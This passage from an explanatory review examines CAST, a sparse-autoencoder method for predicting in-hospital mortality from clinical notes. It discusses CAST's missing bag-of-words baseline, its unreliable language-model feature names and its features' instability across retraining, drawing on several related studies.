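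The first three gains are statistically significant, but the test accounts only for which patients were in the test set. Mu and Chen trained each model once, so some of the differences could come from the models' random starting points.

They also report better calibration, though the predicted risks remain far from the actual rates. About 3.6% of the test patients died, so predicting a 3.6% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.035 (lower is better). For Clinical BERT at layer 11, CAST lowered the score from 0.091 to 0.088, and none of the models they tested scored below 0.05. Like several earlier studies, they gave deaths extra weight in training, which inflates the predicted risks.

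In an ablation of Clinical BERT, Mu and Chen blocked artefact features and, separately, an equal number of mortality-related features. Performance improved when they blocked the artefact features and worsened when they blocked the mortality-related ones, which suggests that the gain depends on which features are blocked.

The main comparison has no bag-of-words model. Linear models over words have matched fine-tuned encoders on other MIMIC outcomes, so the results do not establish that CAST predicts better than word counts would. All the notes also come from one hospital. In Mu and Chen's second test, on MIMIC-III notes from the same hospital, CAST raised the AUROC of Clinical BERT at layer 11 from 0.826 to 0.842, but the autoencoder had been trained partly on MIMIC-III notes. The method is meant to prevent failures when a model moves to a new setting, but nobody has yet tested it at another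 institution.

### What sparse features lose

In CAST, the encoder's later layers still process a dense vector, so CAST is not a linear model over named features. The linear classifier in the last column of the table, which has one fixed weight per feature, is the closest equivalent to a bag-of-words model. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning every time.

The loss is larger for radiology reports. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted sparse features from the reports of patients who had abdominal CT scans and used them to predict 141 later diseases. The average AUROC was 0.72 with the dense vectors and 0.63 with the sparse features. Yet the autoencoder reproduced over 90% of the variation in the dense vectors, so the small remainder must have contained much of the predictive information.

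In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) included the simple baseline that CAST lacks. They predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay, but their model used coded hospital events, such as laboratory results and drugs, instead of notes.

| Features | MIMIC-IV | eICU (208 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense vectors | 0.914 | 0.880 |
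| Event counts | 0.864 | 0.827 |
| Sparse features | 0.836 | 0.871 |

On MIMIC-IV, the sparse features predicted worse than counts of the original events, which need no neural network and already have clear names. On eICU, the sparse features kept nearly all of the dense model's accuracy. So a hospital can't assume that sparse features will beat simple counts on its own data.

### Reading CAST's features

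To explain a prediction, Mu and Chen apply gradient times input to features instead of words, and sum each feature's values over the note. In a check on 30 notes, the method's ranking of features closely matched the ranking found by removing each feature (a rank correlation of 0.976), but its estimates of effect size were off by 38% on average.

The table shows some of the features with the largest effects in Clinical BERT at layer 11, drawn from two versions of the autoencoder. Each effect is an average over the notes in which the feature is active.

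| Name | Effect on score | Example passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Soft" abdomen | +0.21 | "abd : soft" |
| Palliative care | +0.18 | "round of palliative chemo" |
| COPD exacerbation | +0.15 | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain" |
| Independent walking | −0.29 | "activity status : ambulatory - independent" |

An effect of +0.18 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.2, and an effect of −0.29 multiplies them by 0.75. Metastatic disease and acute kidney failure also raise the score, by 0.04 and 0.02. The palliative care and walking features make clinical sense, but a word-count model could use the same information. The example passage for walking looks like a template line, and a weight on the phrase "ambulatory independent" would capture it.

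The other two names are less convincing. A soft abdomen is normally reassuring, yet this feature has the strongest upward effect of all. Mu and Chen show it only in their appendix. The feature's diagnosis code, R19.1, stands for abnormal bowel sounds, but its description mentions normal ones.

The appendix describes the feature named "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, more broadly as any worsening or new symptoms. Its codes include one for a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, probably because the search for codes matched "worsening" to "exacerbation". The example passage reads like standard instructions on when a patient should call the doctor, so the feature may respond to a template and have little to do with lung disease. A clinician who saw only the short name would have no reason to suspect this.

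Mu and Chen's instructions to Gemini may have contributed to such errors. They asked for five medical search terms for every feature, even one that detected formatting, so a diagnosis code listed with a feature is weak evidence about its meaning. They also told Gemini that the encoder predicted mortality, and Gemini classified 79% of the features in the TopK version as mortality-related. Three runs of the same model can produce the same wrong name. No clinician checked the names, which Mu and Chen acknowledge as a limitation.

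### Testing whether a name is right

A useful name should let someone predict which new passages will activate the feature. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested this on features from an encoder used to search medical literature. They gave a language model a feature's name and description along with a new passage, and asked how likely the feature was to be active. The correlation between its answers and the feature's actual activity was 0.44 on the collection that had supplied the names, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. The names therefore help predict when a feature will be active, but they are far from reliable, especially on unfamiliar text.

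A list of the words with the highest TF-IDF values in each feature's top passages worked about as well as the language model's description. For one feature, the list began with "bone" and "osteomyelitis". A hospital could show its clinicians these words instead of relying on a language model's interpretation of them.

Five medical experts did much better than the language model, and their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 features. However, Bouchacourt and Brison had drawn those 30 from the 60 features, out of 3,072, that scored best in the automatic test. The result therefore shows that the best names are good, but it is weak evidence about the quality of a typical name.

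Holland and colleagues used an easier test. A language model was given a feature's name and asked to sort reports into those that activated the feature and those that didn't, and was told that half belonged in each group. With a pass mark of 75%, 88.6% of the names for report features passed at the original site, and 76.6% and 86.7% passed at two others. They tested only features that predicted at least one disease. Radiology reports may also suit this method unusually well, because they are short and mostly describe findings.

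The names of coding features look weaker. Wu and colleagues showed two medical experts four words that strongly activated a feature, with their surrounding text, plus one unrelated word. The experts identified the unrelated word 49% of the time for one type of autoencoder and 56% for another. Guessing would score 20%, but the experts also scored 44% with random features and 45% with the encoder's own numbers. With about 100 trials each, the first autoencoder's lead over these two comparisons could easily be due to chance, and the evidence that the second does better is only suggestive.

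### Whether the same features come back

Even a correctly named feature may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting point and found that 30% of the features recurred in one large example. TopK autoencoders, the kind behind CAST's main results, were less consistent than those with a lasso penalty. In Sainsbury and colleagues' clinical model, 21% of the features recurred across three runs. Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual features as illustrations, not as stable markers of disease.

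The features that recur seem to be the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features mostly respond to rare details of wording or form and have little effect individually. A hospital could therefore train several autoencoders and ask clinicians to review only the features that recur. The artefacts might be harder to identify this way, since many of them are also details of form. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, catalogued 7,712 features of another clinical model, trained on disease histories, and found recording artefacts alongside clinical patterns.

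Mu and Chen report results from a single random seed, so it is unknown how many of CAST's named features would reappear with a different seed. A hospital that retrained the autoencoder might have to name and review most of its features again. Retraining a bag-of-words model can change the weight on "metastatic", but the feature is still the count of that word.
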